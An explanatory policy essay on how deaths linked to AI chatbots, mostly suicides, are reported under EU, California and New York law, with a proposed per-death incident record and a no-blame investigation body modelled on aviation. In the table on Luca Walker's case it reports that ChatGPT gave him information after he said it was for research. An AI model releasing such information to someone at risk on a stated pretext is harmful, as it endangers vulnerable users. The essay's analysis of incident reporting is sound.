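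Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the rules began, including GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case. Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, but usually not general chatbots. Under Article 73, companies must report a death within ten days of learning about it, once they find a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay the high-risk rules it depends on.

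This system is weak because each company makes the first judgement about its own product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and a company that takes this view may conclude that it has nothing to report. It also may not know that a user has died. Mengesha and colleagues add that European authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports, so outside researchers might learn nothing even if a company reported every death.

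California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 1, 2026. One of them, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sixty suicides among users of the same chatbot would not meet that threshold if each was a separate incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow.

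As enacted, SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and to describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts, but it does not require them to report deaths. The first reports are due on July 1, 2027. A higher number of referrals could mean that more users were in danger, that the operator had more users, or that it detected danger more often. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* identifies no validated and highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Two operators with identical users could therefore report very different numbers.

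### A record that researchers could add up

A better system would have one record for each death that officials could update as inquests and lawsuits produced more evidence. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* advises starting any plan to collect incident data with clear goals. Here the main goals would be to count each death once and to show how strong the evidence is. The table lists a short set of proposed fields, filled in for Luca Walker from press reports of his inquest.

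| Field | Luca Walker's death |
|---|---|
| Coded case number shared by every report, inquest and lawsuit | One number, however many articles appear |
| Manner of death, and who determined it | Suicide, determined by a coroner |
| Did anyone look for chatbot use? | Yes, the police |
| Product and model version | ChatGPT, version unclear |
| Source of the evidence about the chatbot | A police officer's testimony |
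| Completeness of the chat log | Unclear, as press accounts describe one night |
| What the chatbot did, both harmful and protective | Suggested sources of help, then gave him information after he said it was for research |
| Other influences considered | Bullying at his former school and a student's earlier death |
| Who judged causation, by which test and with what result | No reported finding that ChatGPT contributed |

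The last row would have prevented the OECD's error by showing readers that no coroner or court had found a causal link. The record should also give separate dates for the death, the first public report and any official finding, so that researchers don't have to rely on a newspaper essay for the date of death.

The most important field for statistics is whether investigators looked for chatbot use. It needs three possible answers: they looked and found it, looked and found nothing, or did not look. Researchers cannot tell from most current death records whether someone never used a chatbot or nobody checked their phone. With this field, they could calculate how common chatbot use was among the deaths investigators had checked, but they would still need living people for comparison.

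The *Leo Barber Prevention of future deaths report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) shows that an official can record gaps in the evidence with little trouble. A few lines give later researchers both the coroner's finding about the online forum and his note that there was "no evidence" of what else Leo had read there.

### Investigation without blame

Even a good form will be mostly empty if companies and witnesses have reasons to stay silent. Aviation addresses this by separating safety investigations from decisions about liability. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can still hear the facts its investigators collected. Pilots can also report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no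 power to punish them.

Health care has adopted some of the same ideas. England set up the Health Services Safety Investigations Body in 2023 to find out what goes wrong in patient care without assigning blame. The law generally prevents it from disclosing what staff tell its investigators, so a nurse can admit a mistake without expecting the admission to be used in a lawsuit.

The AI Incident Database presents aviation as a model, since deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Deaths linked to chatbots are harder to investigate and count. Plane crash investigators know that a plane was involved and often have its flight recorder, but people investigating a suicide may not know whether a chatbot was involved. Airlines also know how many miles their passengers travel, while researchers have to estimate how many people discuss suicide with chatbots. Suicide also depends on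 a person's state of mind, which investigators can't reconstruct from physical evidence alone.

A similar system for chatbot deaths would need an independent body with the legal power to obtain complete logs, safety flags and the model version the person used. Its investigators would interview engineers and safety staff in confidence. They could learn, for example, that staff had warned about a weakness months before a death, or that a safety system had flagged a conversation but nobody was responsible for reading it. The body would publish its findings without naming the person who died, and companies would have to reply.

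An investigative body could not examine every suicide, but it could examine a random sample of deaths along with those that coroners referred to it. Without the random sample, it would see only cases in which someone already suspected a chatbot. At 20 to 50 hours for each psychological autopsy, 200 deaths would take 4,000 to 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for three to six full-time investigators, not counting the time needed to read long chat logs.

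Families may reasonably fear that confidentiality would protect the company. Lawsuits have produced much of the public evidence about these deaths, so keeping chat logs out of court would make things worse. Confidentiality should therefore cover what employees tell investigators and the investigators' own conclusions about cause, but leave the logs and other company records available to families who sue. Companies facing dozens of lawsuits might still prefer to say as little as possible, so the investigating body would also need the power to compel testimony.
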